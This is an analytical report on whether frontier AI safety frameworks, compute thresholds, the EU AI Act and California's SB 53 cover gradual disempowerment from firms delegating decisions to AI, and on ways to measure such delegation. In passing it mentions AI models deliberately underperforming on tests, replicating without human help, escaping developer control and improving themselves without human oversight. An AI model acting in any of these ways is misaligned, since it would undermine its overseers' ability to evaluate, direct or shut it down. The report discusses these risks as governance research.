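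Anthropic describes its thresholds as concerning "capability or usage", and a system reaches the sabotage threshold partly because people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects this to happen first inside AI companies and perhaps later in governments and other high-stakes settings. Heavy reliance is also a large part of delegation, but at this threshold Anthropic recommends a strong argument that the AI systems will not commit sabotage. A purchasing system that faithfully does what its owner wants would not weaken that argument, however many firms use it.

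Anthropic's reason for rewriting its policy is essentially the one-actor test. The overall risk depends on many developers, and if one paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations alone. A related clause in OpenAI's policy lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI announces the change publicly, and that it remains more protective than the rival. Both companies accept that even with weapons, one developer's restraint may achieve little. Restraint by every frontier developer might not be enough to limit delegation, since many firms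 could continue delegating to older or open-weight models.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, counters in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that good practices spread because job candidates, and sometimes customers, come to expect them of other companies too. He says that rivals almost always became more interested in a practice once a few candidates had turned them down because of it. This is testimony about his own company, but the mechanism is plausible for security or testing, which a rival can copy and still sell the same product. It is less plausible for delegation, because a developer that discouraged firms from handing over decisions would lose sales, and so would any rival that did the same.

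The second version of OpenAI's scaling policy, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but no longer persuasion. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting the policy. The Free Press Journal lists changes in monitoring, alignment, security and research into how models reason. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring takes about 20% extra computation. None of these changes concerns the economy or society at large.

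A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, so the term does not cover gradual disempowerment. For example, a firm that would go bankrupt if it switched off its AI purchasing system has not lost control in this sense if it could still switch the system off at any moment.

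### How a developer chooses what to track

Karnofsky proposed five criteria for a good threshold:

1. It is connected to a plausible threat model, with a risk beyond those that society already faces.
2. Reducing the risk to a low level could require difficult safeguards. If cheap and quick ones are enough, a developer can simply adopt them without waiting for a threshold.
3. The potential damage is very high. He looked for a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
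4. Its description can guide the design of what he calls limit evals, the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run. In one such test, a model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon.
5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

To meet the damage criterion, the damage has to remain high after society has reacted. Karnofsky gives the example of AI that is good at fraud, where early cases might lead banks to invest in better detection, shrinking the danger before the losses become too large. Banks have good reason to do this because they bear many of the losses themselves. With harmful delegation, a firm bears little of the loss it causes, as in the invented economy of 1,000 firms, so early signs of harm would give it much less reason to change its behavior. Governments and voters might still react, as Jedlička expects.

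Karnofsky also thinks that, in principle, the damage safeguards prevent should outweigh their downsides, including the benefits lost when a developer delays or restricts a useful product. In the weapons case, the developer can aim its safeguards at a few dangerous requests and leave most useful ones alone. With delegation, the benefits and the possible harm come from the same use, so limiting the harm also removes much of the benefit.

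OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk from it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. These criteria overlap with Karnofsky's, but OpenAI uses them to decide which risks its policy covers, so they are a fair way to find out why the policy leaves out delegation.

### Would delegation meet OpenAI's criteria?

OpenAI's "plausible" criterion requires an identifiable causal path from a capability, enabled by frontier AI, to severe harm. Kulveit and colleagues describe such a path for delegation. Critics doubt that events would follow it to the end, but the criterion does not require the path to be likely. Delegation therefore meets the criterion, although it depends on AI's general usefulness and, unlike weapons, has no specific capability associated with it.

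**Net new.** The outcome must be impossible to bring about with tools such as those available in 2021, without frontier AI. Economy-wide delegation meets this criterion too. Firms already used automated trading and logistics software in 2021, but no economy could have run without most of its human workers. Those older, smaller kinds of delegation do not count against it, because OpenAI asks whether the outcome is possible at the scale and cost described.

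**Instantaneous or irremediable.** Delegation takes years, so it can meet this criterion only by being irremediable, meaning that no feasible measure would prevent the severe harm once the outcome has occurred. A permanent loss of human influence fits this description, but gradual disempowerment is permanent by definition, which leaves open whether a real economy would reach that state. The criterion is also hard to apply in practice, because a developer would need to act while firms could still take decisions back, and the process is still remediable at that stage.

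OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford necessities, could easily be that severe. Milder disempowerment is harder to classify.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an economy produces $10,000 billion a year and households receive $6,000 billion of it. After widespread delegation, it produces $10,500 billion and households receive $5,700 billion. Output has risen by $500 billion while household income has fallen by $300 billion, so whether there is any damage depends on whose losses are counted. If household income had also risen, there would be no damage in dollars, even if people had lost most of their say over what the economy does. This would be less of a problem for Anthropic, because its definition of catastrophic risk sets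 no dollar amount and includes "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

The **measurable** criterion is the hardest for delegation to meet. OpenAI requires evaluations of capabilities that closely track the potential for severe harm, but as the insurer example showed, the same test score can lead to anything from no delegation to complete delegation.

A defender of such a threshold could reasonably point to the word "potential". Tests of office work show how much firms could delegate, even if not how much they will, and a weapons test doesn't predict whether anyone will attack either. But delegation depends far more than a weapons attack does on circumstances outside the model. In the weapons threat model, missing expertise may be the main thing that stops an attacker, so an AI model that supplies it greatly increases the danger.

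Even if the tests were good enough, the developer would still have to pick a score that triggers the safeguards. A weapons threshold at least has a natural place, the point where a novice could succeed. A delegation threshold is harder to place because firms find it worthwhile to delegate at different error rates. In the insurer example, a claim costs 20 + 0.02 × *L* with a person and 1 + *e* × *L* with AI, where *L* is the cost of a wrong decision and *e* is the AI system's error rate. The two are equal when *e* = 0.02 + 19/*L*. An insurer that loses 200 per wrong decision therefore delegates once the error rate falls below 11.5%, one that loses 700 waits until it is below about 4.7%, and one that loses 1,000 until it is below 3.9%. As models improve, more firms find it worthwhile to delegate, but there is no obvious score at which the economy as a whole becomes unsafe.

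### The safeguards suit rare misuse

Suppose that a developer solved the measurement problem and a model crossed its delegation threshold. The developer would then need a response that reduced the harm. Its usual safeguards would do little:

| Safeguard | Effect on someone building a weapon | Effect on economy-wide delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Block a tiny share of requests | Would have to block ordinary paid work |
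| Access for trusted users only | Keeps help away from people with bad intentions | Admits most firms, since their intentions are good |
| Protection of the weights | Makes it harder to steal the model and remove its safeguards | Leaves paying customers unaffected |
| Monitoring of use | Helps the developer find and stop offenders | Could show what customers delegate, but there is no offender to stop |
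| Delay | Gives the developer time to finish its safeguards | Holds back one model while firms use others |

Refusing delegation would lose a developer far more business than blocking weapons requests does. Suppose a developer receives a million requests, one of them for help with a weapon. Its filter catches that request but also wrongly blocks one in every thousand harmless ones. The developer loses about 1,000 requests, or 0.1% of its business, which it can probably afford. But if 300,000 of the million requests ask the model to make business decisions, refusing them all would cut the developer's business by 30%, and many of those customers would delegate to a rival's model instead.

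Developers also prepare for models that cause harm on their own initiative. OpenAI, for example, can argue that a model consistently follows instructions, that it applies human values in new situations, or that people and other AI systems oversee it effectively. These safeguards address a real danger, but they may also make a model more attractive to delegate to. The insurer's distrustful manager would have delegated if there had been better evidence that the AI system was reliable. Reliability is still desirable, but making a model safe to use would not slow delegation and could speed it up.

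Delay seems more promising because it does not require the developer to tell good requests from bad ones. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November 2026 by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, and its chief executive said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic can do much of this work itself. Preparing for delegation would also require liability rules and human oversight at thousands of customers, which six more weeks at Anthropic would not produce.

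Anthropic's formal promise to delay is also conditional. It applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, Anthropic commits to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the commitment ends if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic may still pause in other circumstances, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

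### The self-improvement threshold looks beyond a single model

One existing threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, avoids several of these problems. Both companies define it partly by changes in the work of a whole organisation.

OpenAI places a model at the High level when, compared with 2024, its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. A model reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other would be a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The second sign measures the company's progress, which no test of a model in isolation could do.

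Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration". This means that the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI has automated research. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain (3 × 3). At double the rate, a year brings two years' worth of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

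This threshold was in use by November 2026. METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although people remained in control of the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

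On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing with the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the earlier one concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading. A threshold for delegation would also have to assess where things are heading rather than a single model.

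One could write a similar threshold for other organisations. A bank might reach it when AI could replace all of its loan officers at no more than five times the cost. This would indicate delegation at that bank much better than a score on a weapons test. But with AI research, the company that sets the threshold also employs the researchers, keeps the records and decides how much work to hand over. An AI developer has no such access or control at a bank, and the bank's managers have not committed to the developer's policy.

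Measurement is difficult even for a company observing itself. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic admitted it had not always noticed significant acceleration promptly and might fail to do so in future. A regulator trying to track delegation across thousands of firms would start with far less information.

Company scaling policies also address a different harm from that of economy-wide delegation. OpenAI worries that new capabilities and dangers will appear faster than its staff can find and control them. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work, improve security, examine its models' behaviour systematically and publish reports that outsiders review. These measures should help people supervise automated research, but they do not limit how much of the research AI does.

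Anthropic may go further. According to UA.News, it does not currently expect that it can safely let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, and it is considering a policy change to preserve human control over this work. Amodei also proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. Such rules would limit delegation itself, but only at companies that build frontier models.

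The threshold might still serve as an early warning for the rest of the economy. Karnofsky left some capabilities off his list because another one would probably provide early warning of them. AI that can do the work of research engineers can probably also do many other office jobs. Anthropic chose to evaluate AI research partly because it likely suits the current strengths of AI systems, which is a reason to expect that research to be automated relatively early. But processing insurance claims requires much less capability than replacing a research team, so some firms could delegate a great deal to AI before any developer reached this threshold.

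### Is the omission a fault?

The companies can reply that they never intended these policies to cover everything. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and OpenAI sets a high bar for including a risk so that the most severe ones get enough attention. Karnofsky also supports a short list because if-then commitments are complicated to carry out and make most sense where safeguards are costly or need long preparation.

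Developers have good reasons not to add a delegation threshold to their scaling policies. Nobody knows which evaluation score should trigger it, and developers have no safeguard that would have much effect once it was triggered. A commitment to such a threshold would also be almost impossible to check, and it could weaken the policy's other commitments.

The defence explains less well why OpenAI leaves delegation out altogether. Besides the capabilities it tracks, OpenAI lists research categories for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet its five criteria. It promises to develop threat models and better measurements for them. In the 2025 version, these categories include deliberately underperforming in tests and surviving and replicating without human help. Being hard to measure is a reason to put a risk on this list, so it cannot explain why delegation is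 missing from it. OpenAI could correctly answer that delegation is not a capability, but it would then need to deal with delegation elsewhere.

Anthropic names its Usage Policy as such a place. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that under changes to the policy taking effect in November 2026, customers who use Claude for high-risk purposes, particularly in health, law and finance, must have a person with the authority to review and change its recommendations. This rule governs delegation directly. It applies to a type of use, regardless of the model's test scores, and the customer must carry it out. A similar requirement kept a person in charge of decisions at the fictional insurer.

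The rule binds only Anthropic's customers, who can move to a developer with looser terms. Even under the rule, a reviewer with full authority but only thirty seconds per case may approve nearly everything. A law could apply the same requirement to every insurer and require checks that reviewers have enough time.

A company can reasonably keep its own policy narrow if governments cover what it leaves out. Governments are less likely to do so when legislators start from the same policies. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for frontier AI regulation, including California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

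## Do compute thresholds and frontier-model laws reach diffuse harm?

A law on frontier models has to define which models it covers, preferably before anyone knows what they can do. The United States and the European Union both used training compute. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models above it had to notify the government, report how they protected the model weights, and share the results of tests in which people attacked the model to find weaknesses. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, which sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵, remains in force.

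Economy-wide delegation would cause diffuse harm, which builds up from many small contributions, none serious by itself. A law reaches such harm only if it covers the models involved and defines harm to include slow, cumulative losses.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, concede that risk estimates and capability tests indicate danger more accurately than compute does. But both are hard to produce, and the number of users is unknown before release. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts and calculate it easily afterwards. The companies that supply the computing power can confirm the figure without revealing the developer's secrets. A developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold also usually ends up with a weaker model. These arguments depend on scaling laws, the regular relationships between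 training compute and a model's performance.

Compute thresholds also single out rich companies. By Heim and Koessler's calculation, one Nvidia A100, a chip for training AI models, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. Reaching 10²⁵ would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or about 1,000 for a year. A university laboratory with a few dozen chips has far too few. The thresholds become less exclusive over time, since training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, it takes about 20 months to grow tenfold, which is the difference between the European threshold and the American one.

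The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a similar justification. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) multiplied by the number of training examples, so one threshold can cover both. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but considers it the most suitable one at present. It uses a lower threshold, 10²³, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all, but it allows exceptions. A chess program with a training compute of 10²⁴ is not general-purpose, because it only plays chess.

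### What the number counts and what it leaves out

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. Take an invented model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

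6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is 63% of the European line and about 6% of the American one.

Running the finished model takes only 2 operations per parameter, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ per token. If customers run a trillion tokens a day through it, they use 1.4 × 10²³ operations a day and match the training run after 45 days. Over a year they use about 5.1 × 10²⁵, five times the European threshold, but none of this counts towards it.

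If a business decision takes 10,000 tokens, a trillion tokens a day amounts to 100 million decisions. If the same model had very few customers and made only a hundred decisions a day, its training compute would still be 6.3 × 10²⁴. A model with 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens has a training compute of 4.8 × 10²⁵, well above the European threshold, even if its developer offers it only to a few hundred researchers.

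Lawmakers and researchers disagree about which work on a model counts as training. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data in the compute total. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run because, in the cases they knew of, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to its compute and, with one small exception, at most about 14%. The invented model would need 59% more compute to cross the EU threshold. Even the broader count excludes compute used after the developer releases the model.

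A lower threshold would cover more models, though perhaps not for long. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, collected benchmark scores for more than 5,000 openly available language models and found that the model size needed for a given score had fallen roughly tenfold in a year. He warns that developers may tune models to do well on benchmarks, which can inflate their scores. If a model a tenth the size could replace the hypothetical model after training on the same number of tokens, its training compute would be 6.3 × 10²³ floating-point operations, a sixteenth of the European threshold.

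Puri considered whether tighter limits on computing power would reduce fraud, disinformation and other misuse of AI. He estimated the computing power needed for several harmful campaigns and for ordinary business work such as transcribing customer calls or recommending products. The ordinary work needed more, so limits strict enough to stop the campaigns would stop that work too. A limit meant to slow delegation to AI would have the same drawback.

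### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds support them as a way to select models for closer scrutiny and do not claim that they measure harm. Heim and Koessler want them as an inexpensive initial filter. Evaluations would then determine which safeguards a model needs, and developers could drop early precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. Heim and Koessler think most requirements in a full system of AI regulation should not depend on training compute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise uses compute thresholds to trigger scrutiny and treats capability and risk thresholds as complements with different functions.

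This answers the complaint that compute is a crude measure, but a filter must also catch the models that matter. The first model that can help an amateur build a weapon will probably be among the largest of its time, so the filter should catch it. Delegation often needs only a cheap model, which the filter may miss. Heim and Koessler expect people to use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, which would make compute an indirect measure of reliance. That is plausible when comparing today's best models with much weaker ones, but less plausible among models that are all good enough for office work, where customers also care about price and speed.

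Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could combine training compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models. They object to user numbers as an initial filter because nobody knows them before release. The objection is serious for weapons, since one user on the first day may be enough to cause harm. It matters much less for delegation, which takes years and involves many users, so a regulator could count a model's users after release and still have time to act.

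A compute threshold that covered the right models would achieve little if the duties it triggered did not address diffuse harm. In the EU, the developer of a model above the threshold must assess and reduce "systemic risks", so whether the law covers diffuse harm depends on what that term includes.

### How the AI Act defines systemic risk

Most of the definition in Article 3(65) is broad. A systemic risk has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the model's developer to the companies that build products on it. Recital 110 adds negative effects on democratic processes and economic security, and it links systemic risk to a model's reach as well as its capabilities.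 Recitals impose no duties, but they guide the interpretation of a law. A lasting loss of human influence over the economy would fit all these descriptions, none of which requires a sudden event, a culprit or a malfunction.

The difficulty is a further condition. The risk has to be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call this a conceptual error, because less advanced models can also cause widespread harm. They discuss three possible readings:

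- A type of risk counts only if less advanced models do not pose it. This would exclude delegation, since firms can delegate to ordinary models.
- A risk counts if the most advanced models make it significantly more likely or more severe.
- A risk counts if it comes from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models share them. This would include delegation.

Hacker and colleagues would like the law to cover risks from capabilities that less advanced models share. They conclude, however, that current law covers a risk only if the most advanced models make it significantly greater, partly because the Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as particular to those models.

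Suppose, with invented figures, that firms could profitably hand 40% of their decisions to older models and 45% to the newest ones. A developer could argue that the risk is not specific to the newest models because they add only 5 percentage points, even though nearly half of all decisions are at stake. If older models could take over only 10%, the newest would add 35 points, and the risk would probably count as specific to them. On this reading, the law covers a risk based on how much the newest models add, possibly regardless of how much firms have already delegated.

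Hacker and colleagues also point out that a model can drop out of the most advanced group when competitors release better ones, even though its risks and uses stay the same. This would be a problem for delegation, because a bank that has built its lending around a model may keep it for years. The model could lose its special status when firms depend on it most.

They also object to the required impact on the EU market, which fits poorly with harms such as discrimination, whose economic effects may be indirect. Delegation meets this requirement more easily, because firms that hand hiring, purchasing and lending to AI change markets directly.

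### Can a model qualify through its number of users?

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Under the annex, a model made available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market. The Commission has stated that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents.

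The hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters could therefore still face the stricter duties. If 12,000 European companies had registered to use it, the Commission would have a reason to examine it and perhaps designate it. Of the Act's provisions on frontier models, this one is the most promising for addressing cumulative harm, because it concerns a model's place in the economy.

The extent of the Commission's power to designate models is uncertain. Hacker and colleagues argue that a designated model must still pose a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65), which again ties designation to the most advanced capabilities. Recital 111 supports a broader reading, since it mentions significant impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

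The number of users is also a weak measure of delegation. Two hundred banks that let a model decide who gets a loan delegate far more decisions than 10,000 firms that use one to polish their emails, but the presumption about reach applies only to the email model.

### The four risks that developers must always assess

Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code. Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), and its signatories must assess four risks for every model that the stricter rules cover:

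1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.
2. Loss of control, in the same narrow sense in which OpenAI uses the term.
3. Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
4. Harmful manipulation, in which someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Economy-wide delegation can happen without any of them. But signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They list the risks their model could pose, drawing on examples that include risks to economic security and democratic processes and risks from concentration of power. They then examine possible sources of each risk, such as the number of business users, the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems. Under the code's opening principles, the search for risks should also take account of where current adoption rates are heading. A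 developer that wanted to assess delegation could justify doing so from these passages alone.

The code also names six characteristics that contribute to a risk being systemic. They fit delegation unevenly:

| Characteristic | Help with a weapon | Economy-wide delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Increases with capability | Yes | Yes, until a model is good enough for the work |
| Increases with reach | Somewhat, though one user may be enough | Yes |
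| Can outpace countermeasures | Yes | Unlikely, since it takes years |
| Can trigger other risks | Yes | Yes, for example if households lose income |
| Is hard or impossible to reverse | Yes | Possibly, but critics dispute this |
| Needs only a few actors | Yes | No, it needs many firms |

A risk does not need all six, so signatories cannot exclude delegation merely because it is slow or involves many firms. They must still apply the essential characteristics, which repeat the Act's conditions, including the link to high-impact capabilities.

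Hacker and colleagues doubt that this open search will do much about harms such as discrimination and environmental damage. They are unsure whether developers and the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these rules, will consider such harms in practice, because the focus is clearly on the four named risks. The same doubt applies more strongly to delegation, because the code names discrimination and the environment among its examples but does not name delegation.

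A developer that put delegation on its list would have to write scenarios, estimate the risk, decide whether it was acceptable and, if not, add safeguards. The developer sets the criteria for what is acceptable. It also assesses only the risks "stemming from the model", so it considers only its own share of a collective harm. If ten developers each supplied a tenth of the AI systems in an economy, each could report, perhaps correctly, that its own model made little difference, even if the models together did serious harm. Signatories must gather some information not tied to one model, for example through market analyses, so they might well notice the combined effect. But the code makes each signatory responsible only for its own model.

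### Incident reports need an incident

Signatories must also report serious incidents, which could in principle reveal harms that nobody foresaw. Under Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice, an initial report covers the start and end dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events and the model involved. A developer must file this report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten for a death. The deadline is fifteen days for serious damage to health, property or the environment and for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

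Some harm from delegation would lead to such reports. If a bank's AI system illegally rejected loan applicants because of their ethnicity, the developer of the underlying model might have to file one. But suppose 3,000 banks replace their loan officers over eight years and every decision is lawful. The developer would struggle to identify a start date, a victim or a chain of events, and the banks would probably use models from several companies. A developer can give approximate dates and combine similar incidents in one report, but it still needs an incident to report.

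### California's law is narrower

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in "a single incident". The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user.

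Imagine that 5,000 firms each lose $1 million a year through poor decisions by AI systems, such as choosing a bad supplier. The losses total $5 billion, five times the law's $1 billion threshold, but each is only a thousandth of the threshold and they do not arise from a single incident. Deleting the words "single incident" would not bring these losses under the law, because choosing a bad supplier is not one of the three kinds of behaviour it covers. The losses that matter most in gradual disempowerment, such as lower wages and less influence, are not property damage either.

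Narrow wording makes it clear to a developer what it has to prepare for, and an official can usually tell whether it has happened, which is much harder with an effect on society as a whole. Clear terms may also make up for some of the vagueness elsewhere in these rules. Jackson and colleagues count both SB 53 and the AI Act among the frameworks that call for risk assessments but leave the methods largely undefined. But because California's wording is narrow, a developer could follow the law fully without ever considering delegation. Under the EU's rules, it would at least have to look for risks beyond a fixed list.

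### Would a broader definition help?

Hacker and colleagues propose separating the definition of systemic risk from the choice of which models face stricter duties. Lawmakers may have good reasons to exempt smaller models, such as sparing small companies the cost or keeping the rule clear, but those reasons do not show that the models pose no systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues would therefore drop from the definition both the link to the most advanced models and the required impact on the EU market.

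The framework's own concept of systemic risk comes partly from finance, where the term means the breakdown of a whole system rather than one of its parts. Four criteria determine whether a harm is systemic: its scale, whether it is collective and exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether it may be irreversible, and whether complex connections make it hard to predict or contain. Gradual disempowerment would score high on all four if it happened. The framework also extends beyond single models to several models that fail together, AI inside large online platforms, and AI inside institutions such as banks and police forces.

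Most of their examples still begin with a failure, such as correlated errors, biased policing or false information. Delegation can cause harm without any such failure, so regulators who adopted this framework might still miss it. A broader definition would also leave the duties with the model's developer, who can do little alone about total delegation. It would help modestly by giving the AI Office a clearer basis for asking developers how businesses use their models.

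Hacker and colleagues think that the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. The Digital Services Act's strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whatever technology they use. A threshold based on reach suits platforms because they can count their users, and the harm spreads mainly among those users. But an AI model affects many people who never use it. When a bank's AI system rejects a loan application, the applicant may not know that a model was involved, and the model's developer may not know that the applicant exists. A reach threshold for delegation would therefore have to count decisions inside the firms that use AI.

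## Can economy-wide delegation be measured?

Before anyone can count the decisions that firms hand to AI, they have to settle what counts as handing one over. Discussions of AI "adoption" often run together four quantities:

- Use of AI: whether a firm or worker uses it at all.
- Automation of tasks: how much work AI does that people would otherwise do.
- Delegation of decisions: how many choices AI makes without a person making or seriously reviewing them.
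- Loss of human influence: how far people have lost the ability to change what the economy does.

The fictional insurer shows how AI use, automation, delegation and loss of human influence differ. If its staff polish their letters with AI, the insurer uses AI but automates very little. If AI copies the details of every claim into a database, the insurer has automated a task, though a person still decides who gets paid. Once AI approves and rejects claims by itself, the insurer has delegated decisions. Even then, people may keep their influence, as long as customers can switch insurers, courts can overturn rejections and managers can take the work back.

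A firm can also delegate decisions to AI without automating any work its employees already do. If a shop lets AI reset every price each hour, which no employee ever did, the AI makes thousands of decisions.

### The metrics that Kulveit and colleagues propose

Kulveit and colleagues want to measure the loss of human influence itself, but concede that they have no external reference point to measure it against. For the economy, they suggest tracking labour's share of GDP, AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries. For culture and politics, they suggest measures such as the proportion of widely consumed content made by people, and the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still understand it.

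Labour's share of income is an established statistic, but measuring AI's share would need new accounting, because economists normally divide income between labour and capital and count AI's earnings under capital. It is also unclear what to add up. At the fictional insurer, a person costs 20 per claim and AI costs 1. When AI takes over a claim, a statistician could record either the 1 paid for AI or the 20 that the human work would have cost. The gap between these figures widens as AI gets cheaper.

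Counting major decisions is difficult for a different reason. Suppose a board chooses among three plans, all written by an AI system that also recommended one of them. The board formally made the decision, but it's hard to say whether the board or the AI system primarily made it. A count of major decisions would also miss the insurer's claims, which are individually minor but together make up most of what the insurer does.

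Unsupervised spending looks easier to define, since a firm's accounts often record who approved a payment, and an auditor could add up the payments that no person approved. Anthropic's *Economic Research* page describes Project Deal, a small experiment in which Claude bought, sold and negotiated on behalf of employees in the company's San Francisco office. A statistic would need comparable records from ordinary firms. The regular data series closest to these metrics measure AI use and automation, and provide some evidence about delegation.

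### The Census Bureau counts firms that use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses about their recent use of AI. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of businesses using AI at between 17% and 20% from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, with 20% to 23% expecting to use it within six months. TechInformed reports that a working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis puts use at just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026.

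The Census Bureau changed its survey question about AI in November 2025, which created a break in the series. It had asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A furniture maker that used AI only to screen job applicants could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in December without changing how it used AI. Poleg, who publishes a chart of the series, shows the two wordings separately and warns against reading the jump between them as growth. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that the share of firms using AI had already risen by 68% in the year to September 2025, before the wording changed.

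The result also depends on whether a survey counts firms or individuals. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. These firms accounted for 32% of employment, because large firms use AI more, but not all of their workers necessarily used it. Allen cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. Some workers may use chatbots without the knowledge of the person who fills in their firm's questionnaire.

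The survey's main weakness as a measure of delegation is that firms answer only yes or no. A firm that drafts emails with AI counts the same as one that lets AI choose its suppliers. If every firm eventually answered yes, the figure would stay at 100% however much more they delegated. The survey also covers only businesses, so it leaves out ministries and courts.

Still, the Census Bureau has a representative sample and can change its questions. For the working paper, it asked which business functions use AI and which tasks workers use it for. It could also ask whether AI makes any decisions in a function without a person's approval. Firms have become better at predicting their own AI use. According to TechInformed, firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in the six months after the third quarter of 2023, and it grew by 14%. By late 2025, expectations and results nearly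 matched. Accurate answers about planned delegation would give a government some warning.

### Anthropic separates automation from augmentation

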